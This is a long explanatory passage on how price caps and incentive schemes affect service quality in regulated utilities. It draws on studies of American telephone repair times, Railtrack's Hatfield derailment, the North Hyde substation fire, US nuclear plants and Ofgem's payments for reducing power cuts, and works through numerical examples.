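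Without competition, the estimated effect of price caps on repair time is close to zero, and the delay appears only as competition grows. This is surprising, because competition is supposed to protect quality. More competition went with much faster repairs in rate-of-return states, but had almost no link to repair time in price-cap states. Abel suggests that price caps gave companies more freedom to respond to new rivals by changing their prices. If so, they may have had less need to compete on service. These are the simpler estimates, though, and according to the appendix, the effects of regulation are statistically significant less often after correction.

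### Why the choice of price caps matters

The states that adopted price caps did not do so at random. Abel describes the usual process as a bargain, often after heavy lobbying by the company, which might promise to modernise its network in return for a price cap. If faults then fell, the modernisation might be the cause rather than the cap. Abel also warns that companies may behave unusually well while regulators are deciding whether to renew a plan. *The disparate adoption of price cap regulation* suggests that price caps spread among American telephone companies but not electricity companies partly because electricity companies faced limited competition and had fewer opportunities for such bargains. The same factors may have influenced which states adopted price caps first.

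Ai and colleagues tried to correct for this by predicting each state's choice from its politics. They used the governor's party and share of the vote, the salary of the commission's chair, the size of its staff and whether voters elected the commissioners. They then replaced the actual choice with the predicted one, and for price caps the correlation between the two was 0.90. This removes the bias only if the predictors do not themselves affect telephone service. But the predictors also included unemployment, which may well affect service, since fewer people order new lines in a recession. The method also could not separate the effects of a price cap from those of the promises that came with it.

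The caps also differed from the bare cap in Spence's condition. *Introduction and Background for this Study*, by Economics and Technology, Inc., describes the quality penalties in the formula that Illinois adopted for Illinois Bell in 1994. Prices could rise by inflation minus 4.3%, minus 0.25% for each of eight quality benchmarks that the company missed. On $1,000m of regulated revenue, one miss would cost $2.5m and all eight would cost $20m. California's 1989 price cap had no such penalties and relied on sharing high profits with customers. A study that groups the two states together averages over two quite different incentives.

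### An overall decline, with nothing to compare it to

The economist Noel Uri reached a harsher conclusion in 2003. Uri examined the service that local companies sold to long-distance companies from 1991 to 2000, including installation times, missed commitments, faults and repair times. Uri found that overall quality had fallen and called the results conclusive. Uri proposed lowering the price cap of any company whose overall quality was unacceptable.

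The decline may well have been real, but a trend like this cannot show that price caps caused it. The federal cap on access prices began in 1991, so the data include no earlier period under rate-of-return regulation. They also include no similar companies without a federal cap, because those companies did not have to report. Over the same decade, Congress opened local markets to competition, several of the largest companies merged and internet use increased demand for lines. Any of these could have strained installation and repair crews. In the repair example above, Uri would see the six-hour increase but could not tell that three of those hours would have been added without the cap.

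Aniruddha Banerjee used retail data, which covered different customers from Uri's, and found little sign that incentive regulation itself had made service worse. Banerjee worked for National Economic Research Associates, a consultancy that often advised telephone companies. Sappington (2003), in *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality*, reviewed the research and found that some aspects of service seemed to improve while others deteriorated. Sappington had co-written the 1998 study and published the 2004 one soon after, so the review is not an independent check on them.

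Slower repairs do not by themselves show that customers were worse off. If a line needs repair once every four years, five extra hours per repair comes to 75 minutes a year, and some customers might accept that for a lower bill. In most of the studies Abel reviewed, price caps lowered prices or left them unchanged. But Ai and Sappington found 16.1% higher profit per line in 1998, so customers may not have received all the benefit. They found no difference in operating cost per line, which is hard to reconcile with a general cut in maintenance.

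Poor telephone service also predated price caps. In 1969, under rate-of-return regulation, New York Telephone's service was so bad that a *New York Times* editorial called it "miserable". Noam blames low demand forecasts, maintenance problems and a shortage of skilled workers, none of which the allowed return on capital had prevented.

### Ameritech's service crisis

Averages can also miss damage that builds up slowly. According to eWeek's *Ouch!* (2001), Ameritech won looser price regulation in all five of its states in the 1990s, with price caps replacing rate-of-return calculations. In 1995, a union warned regulators about understaffing and decaying equipment. SBC Communications bought the company in 1999 for about $74 billion. The next spring was wet, and cracked cables failed across the region.

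Ameritech's average repair time rose from about 40 hours in March 2000 to nearly 88 hours by the end of July, according to an analysis published by the Michigan Legislature that drew on newspaper reports and the state's utility regulator. Later reports put the average at 115 hours in August. Many customers waited much longer, at least one of them for more than seven weeks.

The company blamed bad weather, high demand and a wave of retirements. About 10% of its experienced technicians retired that year, compared with the usual 1%, because of favourable pension rules. But the chair of the Illinois commission pointed out that the company had kept offering generous early-retirement terms even as the shortage became critical. Consumer advocates and several state regulators traced the problem to the price caps, which had let Ameritech keep what it saved on staff and maintenance. The takeover makes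 the cause harder to isolate, since savings that raised Ameritech's profits also made it more attractive to a buyer. Still, the long delay between the cuts and the breakdown fits what regulators should fear when a company puts off maintenance, and the quality penalties in Illinois did not prevent the breakdown.

### Paying the penalty or fixing the service

A company will tend to pay a penalty rather than fix its service if the fix would cost more. Wisconsin secured $10m from Ameritech. Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate penalties, reports that the money went to 90,000 customers, or about $111 each. Ohio imposed about $11m in penalties. Together these came to roughly 1% of the $2 billion a year that Ameritech said it was investing in the region. Regulators then threatened another $122m, and Ohio stopped the company from paying dividends until it met minimum standards. SBC brought in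 repair crews from as far away as the East Coast. Monthly complaints to Ohio's regulator fell from more than 1,500 in September to about 340 in November. The larger threat may not explain the whole drop, because bad publicity and better weather may also have helped.

US West, the local telephone company in much of the western United States, kept paying penalties for poor service. Under a 1998 agreement in Colorado, it had to meet basic service standards or return up to $15m a year to customers, according to Voice Media Group's *Colorado Misses the Call*. The Colorado PUC (2000), the state's utility regulator, announced that customers were due at least $6.9m for the company's performance in 1999. In Minnesota that year, the company repaired 59% of dead lines within two days, against a standard of 95%, according to *QWEST*, a state record named after the company that took over US West in 2000.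 These cases show that the prospect of paying was not enough to secure good service, though they don't prove that managers compared the penalties with the cost of repairs and chose to pay.

Qwest's service improved in Oregon. The state's Public Utility Commission fined the company $725,000 in 2000, and the fines fell steadily after that. By October 2002, Qwest was meeting the state's standards for repairs and new lines, and no customer was waiting for an overdue line. Regulators credited their own efforts as well as Qwest's, but demand for new lines had also weakened by then.

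Low total penalties can also mean that a scheme is working. In 1972, New York introduced rebates of up to 20% for customers of an exchange with three consecutive months of very poor service. The company paid out only about $200,000 that year and nothing over the rest of the period that Noam covers, even though the state tightened the standards twice. The threat of rebates may have been enough to prevent very poor service, or the "very poor" threshold may have been so low that the company could easily stay above it.

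California provides a later example, though not a test of price caps. In 2006, the state removed most price and profit controls from AT&T and Verizon because it expected competition to protect customers. Economics and Technology, Inc.'s *Conclusions and Recommendations*, written for the state regulator, examined service from 2010 to 2017. AT&T's service was worst in the exchanges that had lost the smallest share of their lines. The smallest exchanges lost 56% of their lines and the largest lost 73%. The consultants concluded that AT&T gave the least attention to its most captive customers, as Spence's condition would predict. AT&T could also raise its prices, which a capped company could not. The smallest exchanges may be more expensive to maintain, but the consultants found no evidence that size caused the poor service.

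California's standard required companies to repair 90% of dead lines within 24 hours. From 2016, a company that missed it for three months or more faced a fine, but the fine was the same whether it repaired 80% on time or 20%. A company that expected to miss the target therefore could not reduce its fine by coming closer. AT&T never met the standard during the study period. Verizon met it only in February and March 2016, after the regulator made compliance a condition of selling its California business to Frontier, as part of a $10.54 billion deal. A company can meet the standard for two months by adding crews, without making lasting repairs, and Frontier did not meet it in any of the 21 months the study covered after the sale.

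## Choosing what to measure, and what happens to the rest

Any regulator that pays for quality can tie payments only to what it can measure, and managers decide how much attention to give everything else. California had this difficulty with telephone repairs.

### One visible task and one hidden task

The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which opens with the example of a dispute over paying teachers for test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which nobody was measuring.

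The same problem can arise in an electricity network. Suppose a manager divides effort between restoring power after faults, which the regulator can count, and inspecting old equipment, which it cannot. Call the amounts of visible and hidden work t₁ and t₂. The manager's burden, in £m, is:

**burden = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k × t₁ × t₂ − m × (t₁ + t₂)**

The number m stands for professional pride, which leads the manager to do some work without a reward. If k is positive, doing more of one task makes the other more tiring. The regulator pays a reward g for each unit of visible work and nothing for hidden work. The manager does more of each task until the burden of one more unit equals its reward. With k = 0.5 and m = 6, that gives t₁ = 4 + 4g/3 and t₂ = 4 − 2g/3.

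Customers value a unit of visible work at £3m. The last two columns show their total benefit minus the burden that the reward adds, for two possible values of hidden work:

| Reward per visible unit | Visible work | Hidden work | Net benefit if a hidden unit is worth £3m | Net benefit if a hidden unit is worth £6m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 4 | 4 | £24.0m | £36.0m |
| £1.5m | 6 | 3 | £25.5m | £34.5m |
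| £3m | 8 | 2 | £24.0m | £30.0m |
| £6m | 12 | 0 | £12.0m | £12.0m |

If both kinds of work are equally valuable, the best reward is £1.5m, half of what visible work is worth. Paying the full £3m is no better than paying nothing. If hidden work is worth twice as much as visible work, any reward for visible work does harm, even though the regulator measures it perfectly.

Applied to this example, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward is:

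**best g = (v₁ − k × v₂) / (1 + rσ² × (1 − k²))**

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values of visible and hidden work, σ² is the size of the random error in the measure, and r is the manager's dislike of risk. The table is for the case with no error, and any error would make the best reward even smaller.

In the extreme case, an hour spent on either task is equally tiring. Any reward for visible work then leads the worker to do no hidden work, so fixed pay is best if hidden work is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial clients, who can specify and check quality more easily, often do.

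The argument for weak rewards depends on m, because a manager with no pride in the job would do no hidden work even on fixed pay.

### When the tasks help each other

The result reverses if the tasks are complementary, that is, if doing one makes the other easier. For example, a crew that knows its equipment from inspections can restore power faster. If k is −0.5 and m is 2, the manager again does 4 units of each task without a reward. A reward of £3m raises visible work to 8 and hidden work to 6. If both are worth £3m a unit, the best reward is £4.5m. This is more than the visible work alone is worth because the reward also brings extra inspections.

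So a regulator cannot predict the effect of a reward until it knows whether the tasks compete. Whether they do may depend on the period considered. Replacing a cracked rail means closing the line this week, but it prevents delays next year.

### Weaker incentives to cut costs

A price cap always rewards a firm for cutting costs. In *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) studied how strong that reward should be when quality also matters. Their answer depends on when customers can judge quality, according to *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey of the work that won Tirole the Nobel prize in economics.

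If customers can judge quality before they buy, the regulator can infer it from sales, so it can reward sales and keep a strong incentive to cut costs. If customers find out only afterwards, a manager who cares mainly about this year's profit can cut quality without losing sales right away. The regulator then has only one instrument, the share of costs it reimburses, for pursuing both low costs and good quality. The more it cares about quality, the larger the share it should reimburse, which weakens the incentive to cut costs.

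Safety on a network is harder still, because most customers never learn how close a transformer came to failing.

However, a modest cut in incentive power may achieve nothing. In the tree-cutting example, the company would still not trim the trees at an incentive power of 0.4, but it would have less reason to save money elsewhere. Even if its managers would give up £0.5m a year to avoid complaints and bad publicity, they would choose the £2m of trimming only if the company bore about a quarter of the cost or less. In *Market Failures and Public Policy*, Tirole (2014) recommends combining powerful cost incentives with closer monitoring of quality, which is the better course where monitoring is possible.

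### Savings that no contract forbids

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, managers neglect hidden work because visible work takes up their effort. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) considers savings that directly cause damage, such as hiring fewer or cheaper prison guards. The government cannot list every such change in advance, so the contractor can make unlisted ones without breaking the contract. The model compares private contractors with public employees, but Hart, Shleifer and Vishny point out that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract of this kind.

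Let e be the money's worth of effort that managers put into finding savings, c(e) the amount saved and h(e) the harm to quality. The company stops when another pound of effort saves exactly a pound, but society would want it to count the harm as well:

**company's choice: c′(e) = 1**

**best choice: c′(e) − h′(e) = 1**

Suppose effort e saves the company c(e) = 4√e and harms customers by h(e) = e, all in £m. The company maximises its profit by putting in £4m of effort, which saves £8m and leaves a profit of £4m. Customers lose £4m, so the net gain is zero. With £1m of effort, the company would save £4m and customers would lose £1m, for a net gain of £2m.

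Public ownership weakens the incentives both to cut costs at the expense of quality and to improve service. In the model, a contractor with an idea for better service has to bargain with the government for payment and gets half the gain. A public employee may get less, because the government can carry out part of the idea without the employee. Hart and colleagues therefore find the case for public provision strongest where cost-cutting does the most damage to quality.

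### Railtrack and the Hatfield derailment

Railtrack owned Britain's railway tracks and signals, and the government sold it to shareholders in 1996. The rail regulator had already capped what Railtrack could charge train companies. The charges had to fall by 8% at first and then by 2% a year in real terms until 2001. About nine-tenths of the charge for passenger trains was fixed, so Railtrack earned little from extra trains, even though they wore out its rails faster.

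Railtrack also paid train companies when it caused more delay than a benchmark, and received money when it caused less. In 1999, the regulator, Tom Winsor, ordered it to cut delays by 12.7% within a year or pay £4m for each percentage point it fell short. None of these payments depended directly on the condition of the track. Delays fell in the first years after privatisation, but the number of broken rails rose from about 750 in 1997/98 to about 950 in 1998/99.

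Broken rails delay trains, so the delay payments gave Railtrack some reason to maintain its track. But slowing trains over a cracked rail, one of the simplest ways to protect passengers, also causes delay. The payment for that delay was certain and immediate, whereas Railtrack paid nothing for leaving the rail alone unless it broke. In the short run, the payments therefore penalised Railtrack for slowing trains as a precaution.

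On 17 October 2000, an express from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at about 115 miles an hour, killing four people and injuring more than 70. A rail full of fatigue cracks had shattered under the train. Engineers knew the rail was in poor condition, and a replacement had lain beside the line since the spring, but nobody had imposed a speed limit. The independent board investigating the derailment concluded in 2006 that the maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had managed inspections badly. It also found that Railtrack had failed to supervise the contractor or to run an effective rail renewal programme.

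Railtrack did not know how many other rails were in the same state, so it imposed more than 1,200 speed restrictions. The disruption and compensation cost it more than £500m, and the government put it into administration a year after the crash.

This sequence fits the theory well, but it does not separate the effect of the price control from other causes. Railtrack had also lost much of its engineering knowledge by handing maintenance to outside contractors. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Andrew Evans, 2007) found that the rate of fatal train accidents continued to fall after privatisation. Fatal accidents are too rare to reveal a decline in the track within a few years. The number of broken rails gave an earlier warning, but Railtrack's income did not depend on that number.

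### The substation fire that closed Heathrow

At 23:21 on 20 March 2025, a transformer failed and caught fire at National Grid's North Hyde substation in west London. Heathrow airport closed for most of the next day. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that balances Britain's electricity supply, gave the official account in its *North Hyde Review Final Report*.

Moisture inside a bushing, an insulated fitting that carries a high-voltage conductor into the transformer, most likely caused the fire. Oil samples had shown a raised moisture level in July 2018, nearly seven years earlier. Under National Grid's own guidance, such a reading meant a possible "imminent fault", according to Gulf News' *Heathrow power outage was due to equipment issue known for years*. Nobody dealt with the moisture, and National Grid deferred basic maintenance due in 2022, New Energy World reports.

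Watt-Logic (2025), an energy commentary site, reports further details from the inquiry. Engineers tried several times to schedule the overdue work, but it never went ahead. In 2023, National Grid lengthened the interval between basic maintenance visits from four years to five, and between major ones from 11 years to 15. The transformer's last basic maintenance was in 2018, so it was overdue on either schedule. A 2022 inspection also found that the substation's fire-suppression equipment did not work, and National Grid had not repaired it by the time of the fire. The London Fire Brigade thought working equipment would have made little difference.

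Ofgem opened an investigation into National Grid when the report appeared in July 2025. It also asked the company to arrange an independent audit of 20 substations. According to Ofgem's *National Grid Electricity Transmission*, the auditor, DNV, judged that the company followed good practice overall in managing its equipment. Ofgem still told National Grid to review five broad areas. The company announced its own review of how it samples oil and handles the results.

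The audit makes a general collapse of maintenance unlikely, and the published findings do not attribute the missed work to the price control. The case is better evidence that outage measures can miss a safety risk. The company had the reading that warned of the failure, but a regulator tracking power cuts would have seen nothing wrong until the night of the fire. More time passed between the warning and the failure than usually passes between British price reviews, so a company could keep the savings from postponed work for a whole review period before any damage showed.

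Another gap is that the customer minutes lost measure gives an airport no more weight than a house. NESO found that network operators generally did not know which of their customers were critical national infrastructure.

### American nuclear plants

The strongest evidence against a simple version of the theory comes from nuclear power. By the early 1990s, many American state regulators were rewarding or penalising utilities according to how much electricity their reactors produced. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, warned in a 1991 policy statement that some of these schemes could harm safety. It was most concerned about schemes that set sharp thresholds between reward and penalty or measured performance over short periods.

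Suppose a utility pays a penalty if a reactor produces less than 70% of its maximum output over the year. In December, the reactor is heading for 71%, and an engineer wants to shut it down for a week to check a valve. Losing a week at full power would lower the figure by about 1.9 percentage points, to 69.1%, so the utility has a strong reason to wait until January. It would have less to gain by waiting if it were paid for each unit of output, with no threshold, or if output were averaged over several years.

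A larger change followed when states restructured their electricity markets. Utilities with regulated prices sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. The new owners kept the revenue from every extra hour of operation, and some policymakers feared that they would keep reactors running when they should shut them down.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Catherine Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with those at reactors that stayed with utilities. The measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious enforcement actions by the NRC. Hausman found no evidence that safety had deteriorated, and on some measures it improved. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found in 2012 that reactors produced about 10% more after the change, so the owners had responded strongly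 to the new incentive.

A likely explanation is that good maintenance at a nuclear plant protects both output and everyday safety. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, and its owner loses all of that revenue when an equipment failure shuts it down. The NRC also keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to close, so safety work was never fully hidden from regulators. Many of the buyers were specialists that already ran several reactors, and their experience may account for some of the improvement.

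These results are consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which predicts improvement when tasks are complementary. But they rule out the claim that a strong profit motive always damages safety, so it has to be shown for each industry that the tasks compete. The results also can't show how the profit motive affects the risk of the worst accidents, because no American reactor melted down in the period. In 2002, engineers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had corroded most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, even though the plant's official performance indicators had all been good.

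### Testing a proposed measure

A regulator can ask four questions before it attaches money to a measure. Do people value what it counts? Can an outsider verify it? Can the company improve the figure without improving the service? And does it move before the harm or after it? The table applies these questions to measures from the cases above:

| Measure | Valued? | Verifiable? | Hard to game? | Timing |
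|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes without power | Yes, for ordinary power cuts | Yes | Fairly, with fixed counting rules | After the harm |
| Train delays | Yes | Yes, with disputes over blame | No; running trains at full speed over doubtful track helps | After the harm |
| Broken rails | Yes, as a derailment risk | Yes | Fairly | Before a derailment, but after the cracks |
| Overdue maintenance | Indirectly | Yes, by audit | No; the company can lengthen the interval | Before the harm |
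| High moisture readings left without action | Indirectly | Only if outsiders see the samples | Partly; the company can sample less often | Before the harm |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | Yes | Yes | Partly; operators may hesitate to shut down | Often before an accident |

A measure is a good candidate for direct payment if people value it, outsiders can verify it and it is hard to game. In *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, Armstrong and Sappington (2005) describe schedules that pay for several aspects of quality, at rates that reflect what customers gain or lose from each. The regulator does not need to know what each improvement would cost, because the company can work out which ones are worth making. Britain uses this approach for ordinary faults, paying companies for fewer and shorter power cuts.

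Early warnings are more useful for safety but usually make poor targets for payment. If a regulator paid a bonus for having little overdue maintenance, a company could earn it without any extra visits by lengthening the interval between them, as National Grid did in 2023. (There may be sound engineering reasons for a longer interval.) Early warnings are better used to trigger action. The regulator can require the company to report every high reading and, by a fixed date, either repair the equipment or justify leaving it. Someone outside the company has to check the reports, since companies can falsify them, as happened with sewage data in England.

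Some hidden work will fail all of these tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of job design suggests giving that work to different people from those who do the easily measured work. A network company could, for example, pay inspectors a fixed salary, let them choose which transformers to open, and protect their budget when it needs to save money.

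## Paying for reliability: interruption incentives in electricity distribution

Regulators can tie revenue to power cuts more easily than to most kinds of quality, because customers care about cuts and an auditor can count them. Since April 2002, British electricity distributors have earned more when their customers suffer fewer and shorter cuts, and less when they suffer more. On average, service in Britain had been improving until then, though critics of price caps often assume it had been getting worse.

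### Britain before the payments

The government privatised the electricity distributors in England and Wales in December 1990 and those in Scotland in 1991. All were under price caps. According to Ofgem's *2001/02 Electricity Distribution Quality of Supply Report* (2003), customer interruptions (CI) fell by 11% between 1991/92 and 2001/02, and customer minutes lost (CML) fell by at least 30%. In 2001/02 the averages were 87.4 interruptions per 100 customers and 83.7 minutes per customer, which implies starting levels of about 98 and at least 120. The real improvement was probably larger, because the older recording systems tended to undercount the customers affected.

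In 2001, Preetum Domah and Michael Pollitt also found that service had improved. Their figures cover 1985 to 1998, so they include several years of public ownership.

This counts against the theory that a capped company neglects quality, but doesn't refute it. The first price caps were generous, letting prices rise on average 2.5% a year faster than inflation, so the companies had little need to skimp on quality. Later reviews were much tougher, yet some of the largest improvements came after them, according to the companies' own figures. Western Power Distribution reported that minutes lost in south-west England fell by 52% between 1995 and 2000, and Scottish Hydro-Electric reported a fall of 62% from 1996.

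New technology probably explains a good part of this. London's distributor installed about 5,000 devices that let engineers reroute power without sending a crew to the substation. It estimated that they saved each customer about 20 minutes of interruption a year. Remote switching also saves some labour, so a capped company has a reason to buy it even if nobody pays for reliability.

The companies were also lucky in the final year, 2001/02. Several reported mild weather. An outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease kept engineers off farmland, which reduced the number of planned power cuts for maintenance.

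Britain had some quality rules before 2002. A household left without power for more than 18 hours could claim £50, unless an exemption such as severe weather applied. Distributors made only 241 of these payments in 2001/02. At £50 each, that is about £12,000 nationwide, too little to affect any company's budget.

### What the averages missed

Some service was poor. Four of the 14 distributors missed their targets for reconnecting customers within three hours. The distributor for southern Scotland answered 75.3% of customers' letters within ten working days, against a standard of 100%. Repeated storms had made north Northumberland the north-east distributor's worst-served area, where major improvement work began only in February 2002. These failures to meet a standard do not show that service had declined since privatisation.

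A bigger gap in the evidence concerns storms. In October 2002, a gale cut off about two million customers, some for more than a week. The 2001/02 figures could not show how the networks would cope with such a storm, because only two companies had suffered severe weather that year.

Telephone service is harder still to judge. From 2002, Ofgem commissioned a monthly survey of people who had called their distributor about a power cut or a danger. Callers rated the staff's politeness and willingness to help, and the accuracy and usefulness of the information, from 1 to 5. No comparable scores exist for the 1990s, so nobody can tell whether service had declined.

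The claim that price caps reduced quality until payments began is therefore wrong for average power cuts in Britain. For storms and telephone calls, the evidence is inconclusive.

### Counting before paying

Ofgem spent the first year of its project on measurement. Its *Regulatory Instructions and Guidance version 2* (2002) gave every distributor the same definitions of CI and CML, which count only power cuts of three minutes or longer.

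CML depends on when each group of customers gets its power back. Suppose a fault cuts off 10,000 of a network's 1 million customers. Crews restore 9,000 of them after 40 minutes and the rest after three hours. The fault adds 1.0 to CI and 0.54 to CML. If a remote switch reconnects 6,000 of the 9,000 within two minutes, those customers are not counted in either measure, and the fault adds 0.4 to CI and 0.3 to CML.

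Customers do benefit from the switch, but the three-minute rule overstates the benefit because it counts a two-minute cut as no cut. Short interruptions were common in 2001/02, averaging 75 per 100 customers across Britain and 285 in northern Scotland. Ofgem collected these figures but did not base any financial incentives on them.

Distributors had to record CI and CML with at least 95% accuracy overall, and 90% for faults on the low-voltage wires that run to people's homes. Auditors checked the records every summer. The first audit showed why this had to come before any payment:

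| Distributor | CI reported for 2001/02 | CI after the audit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire | 58.7 | 78.8 | +34% |
| Eastern England | 82.9 | 102.0 | +23% |
| North-west England | 49.4 | 56.5 | +14% |
| South Wales | 128.4 | 120.7 | −6% |

Ofgem attributed the large corrections to new measuring systems that companies had introduced partway through the year. If payments had already begun, Yorkshire's distributor would have received money because it had failed to count some interruptions.

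Ofgem also asked for fault rates, such as the number of faults per 100 kilometres of line. These can reveal ageing equipment even when quick switching keeps customers from noticing the faults. The new scheme paid companies nothing for improving fault rates, so they served only as an early warning for the regulator.

### Targets and exclusions

Each distributor had its own targets, because a rural network of overhead lines has more faults than London's buried cables. Ofgem set the targets in December 1999 and later restated them to fit the new definitions. Some were demanding, such as the one for south-west England, which had to cut its interruptions from 103.9 to 80.5 by 2004/05, a fall of 22%. South Wales, however, had a target of 152.8 when its actual figure was already 120.7, so its interruptions could have risen by a quarter and still met the target.

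A loose target costs customers extra money but does not necessarily weaken the company's incentive to improve. A company that earns £0.60 for each customer minute it saves earns that amount whether it starts above or below the target. The target determines how much customers pay in total. Brown and Sappington point out that a regulator can reduce this extra cost over time by promising the rewards only for a limited period.

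Tightening a company's target to match its improved record can discourage investment. Suppose a distributor spends £10m on an automation project that earns it £3m a year in rewards. If the regulator tightens the target after two years, the distributor will have earned only £6m, £4m less than it spent. If the target instead depends on other companies' performance, the project keeps earning rewards.

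The scheme did not include interruptions that began on other companies' networks in a distributor's number of interruptions, but it did count 10% of their duration, since a distributor can often help restore supply. A distributor could also ask Ofgem to exclude an exceptional event. Ofgem then considered whether the distributor had taken all reasonable steps to reconnect its customers.

These adjustments can determine whether a distributor meets its target. Ofgem accepted four of the six claims that the two ScottishPower distributors made for 2001/02. In southern Scotland, adjusted interruptions fell from 76.3 to 59.9, and minutes lost from 87.5 to 63.8. The interruption target was 66.4, so the distributor met it only because of the adjustments. Excluding storms protects companies from bad luck, but it also means the scheme gives them little reason to prepare for the storms Ofgem excludes.

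### Limits on gains and losses

Ofgem limits how much a distributor can gain or lose for its reliability. The first scheme put about 2% of revenue at stake, and the 2004 review raised this to 3%. Brown and Sappington report that under the price control that began in 2015, reliability could change a distributor's return by up to 2.5 percentage points. In Hawaii, the utility pays nothing if its reliability is within one standard deviation of its historical average, and the largest penalty is 0.2 percentage points.

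The difference between the two limits matters if a limit is smaller than the cost of preventing interruptions. Suppose a network has a rate base of £1,000m, of which shareholders provide £425m. If the limits apply to the shareholders' return, the British one is worth £10.6m a year and the Hawaiian one £0.85m. A company that had to spend £2m on tree-cutting to avoid the Hawaiian penalty would do better to pay the penalty. The British limit is high enough to justify that work, but a company can still reach it in a very bad year. At £0.60 per customer per minute, a company with 1 million customers reaches the limit about 18 minutes from its target, and further minutes of interruption add nothing to its penalty.

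### The price of a minute

The payment itself is simple:

**payment = rate × (target CML − actual CML) × number of customers**

As Brown and Sappington explain, the rate should equal the value customers place on a minute of supply, so that the company makes only improvements worth their cost. That value is hard to measure. Surveys usually ask what people would pay to avoid a power cut, or what compensation they would accept for one, and the second figure tends to be much higher. Ofgem was still planning its customer research in 2003, a year after the payments began, so the first rates could not have reflected it. Interruptions have a separate rate because even a brief cut can stop a machine or wipe out unsaved work. For the 2015 price control, Ofgem valued an interruption at about £15 and a minute without power at just under 40p.

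In the tree-cutting example, trimming costs £2m a year and saves each of 1 million customers 5 minutes of interruption, so the company will do it if the rate is above £0.40 a minute. At a rate of £0.60, which is what customers think avoiding a minute is worth, the company earns £3m and makes a profit of £1m.

This assumes that the company bears the whole cost of trimming. If its incentive power is 0.5, customers pay half the bill and the threshold falls to £0.20. A rate of £0.60 is then too generous. Suppose a second round of trimming, further from the lines, costs £4m and saves another 5 minutes. Customers value those minutes at only £3m, so nobody should do the work:

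| Company's gain or loss | First round (costs £2m, worth £3m) | Second round (costs £4m, worth £3m) |
|---|---|---|
| Bears all costs, rate £0.60 | +£1m | −£1m |
| Bears half the costs, rate £0.60 | +£2m | +£1m |
| Bears half the costs, rate £0.30 | +£0.5m | −£0.5m |

In the middle row, the company goes ahead with the second round. Customers pay £2m towards the work and £3m in rewards, and get £3m of reliability. This is gold-plating under a price cap, and the quality incentive itself causes it. The last row shows the solution:

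**best rate = value of a minute × share of costs the company bears**

A regulator that changes how costs are shared between the company and its customers should also change its reliability rates. If the company bears different shares of two kinds of spending, the same rate can be too low for one and too high for the other.

### British reliability since 2002

By 2024/25, interruptions and minutes lost had both fallen to roughly half their 2001/02 levels. Ofgem's *Annual report* on electricity distribution for that year describes clear long-term progress. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the recent figures exclude severe weather while the earlier averages of 87.4 and 83.7 included it.

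Halving over 23 years means falling by about 3% a year. In the decade before the payments, interruptions fell by about 1% a year and minutes lost by at least 3.5% a year. The payments may have helped to reduce the number of power cuts, but the time lost was already falling at least as fast before they began. Brown and Sappington cite Victor Ajayi, Karim Anaya and Michael Pollitt (2022), who found that British service quality improved when price controls included explicit rewards for it. But every distributor came under the scheme on the same day, so there is no British distributor outside it to compare them with.

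The scheme has recently cost the companies money. Over the first two years of the current price control, from April 2023 to March 2025, penalties exceeded rewards by £50.9m. That is less than £1 a year for each customer, and roughly 14% of the most the companies could have earned. Other incentives more than made up for it. The table sets each group's result beside its total spending:

| Company group | Net reward or penalty | As a share of the maximum reward | Spending compared with allowance |
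|---|---|---|---|
| SP Energy Networks | +£4.9m | 9% | −4% |
| Electricity North West | +£1.3m | 5% | −9% |
| UK Power Networks | −£6.3m | −8% | −6% |
| National Grid | −£14.0m | −13% | −7% |
| SSEN | −£18.0m | −33% | +4% |
| Northern Powergrid | −£18.7m | −40% | −13% |

Underspending did not always accompany a poor result. Northern Powergrid spent the least compared with its allowance and had the worst result, as a critic of price caps might expect, but Electricity North West also underspent and earned a reward. SSEN overspent and still paid a large penalty. Six groups are too few to establish a pattern, and the allowances cover much more than reliability.

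A distributor can incur a penalty even when its service improves. Suppose it cuts its minutes lost from 42 to 40, while the regulator lowers its target from 45 to 37. The distributor goes from beating its target by 3 minutes to missing it by 3.

Tougher targets probably explain most of the £50.9m net penalty over the two years. Ofgem describes the current targets as deliberately challenging, and most companies improved between the first year and the second, as the net penalty fell from about £29.7m to £21.2m. But in south-west England, both interruptions and minutes lost rose in the second year, and northern Scotland's performance also got worse. Separating the effect of tougher targets from that of worse service would require applying the previous control's targets to each network's recent results. The totals may also change, because they rely on the companies' own claims for severe weather,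 which Ofgem had not finished assessing.

The networks are doing better at preventing power cuts than at ending them. In 2024/25, ten of the 14 met their targets for interruptions, but only three clearly met their targets for minutes lost. Automation may be part of the reason, because a switch that reconnects most customers within three minutes removes the easy cases and leaves those that need a repair crew.

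The next price control starts in April 2028 and may extend the payments to power cuts shorter than three minutes. That would stop a company from improving its score just by turning long cuts into short ones. It would also make automation less profitable, so the rate for a short cut should be well below the rate for a long one.

### American utilities with and without standards

The United States offers a better comparison because states chose different rules. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka (2010) studied American utilities from 1993 to 1999. According to Brown and Sappington's account of the study, power cuts lasted longer under incentive regulation, except where the plan included explicit financial penalties for poor service. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka found no clear increase in the number of cuts.

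This is the most direct support for the view that price caps harm reliability unless the regulator adds a quality incentive. It also fits the theory. How long a power cut lasts depends heavily on repair crews, and a company can save money on crews immediately. The number of power cuts depends more on the condition of the network, which declines more slowly, so a seven-year study could easily miss the damage.

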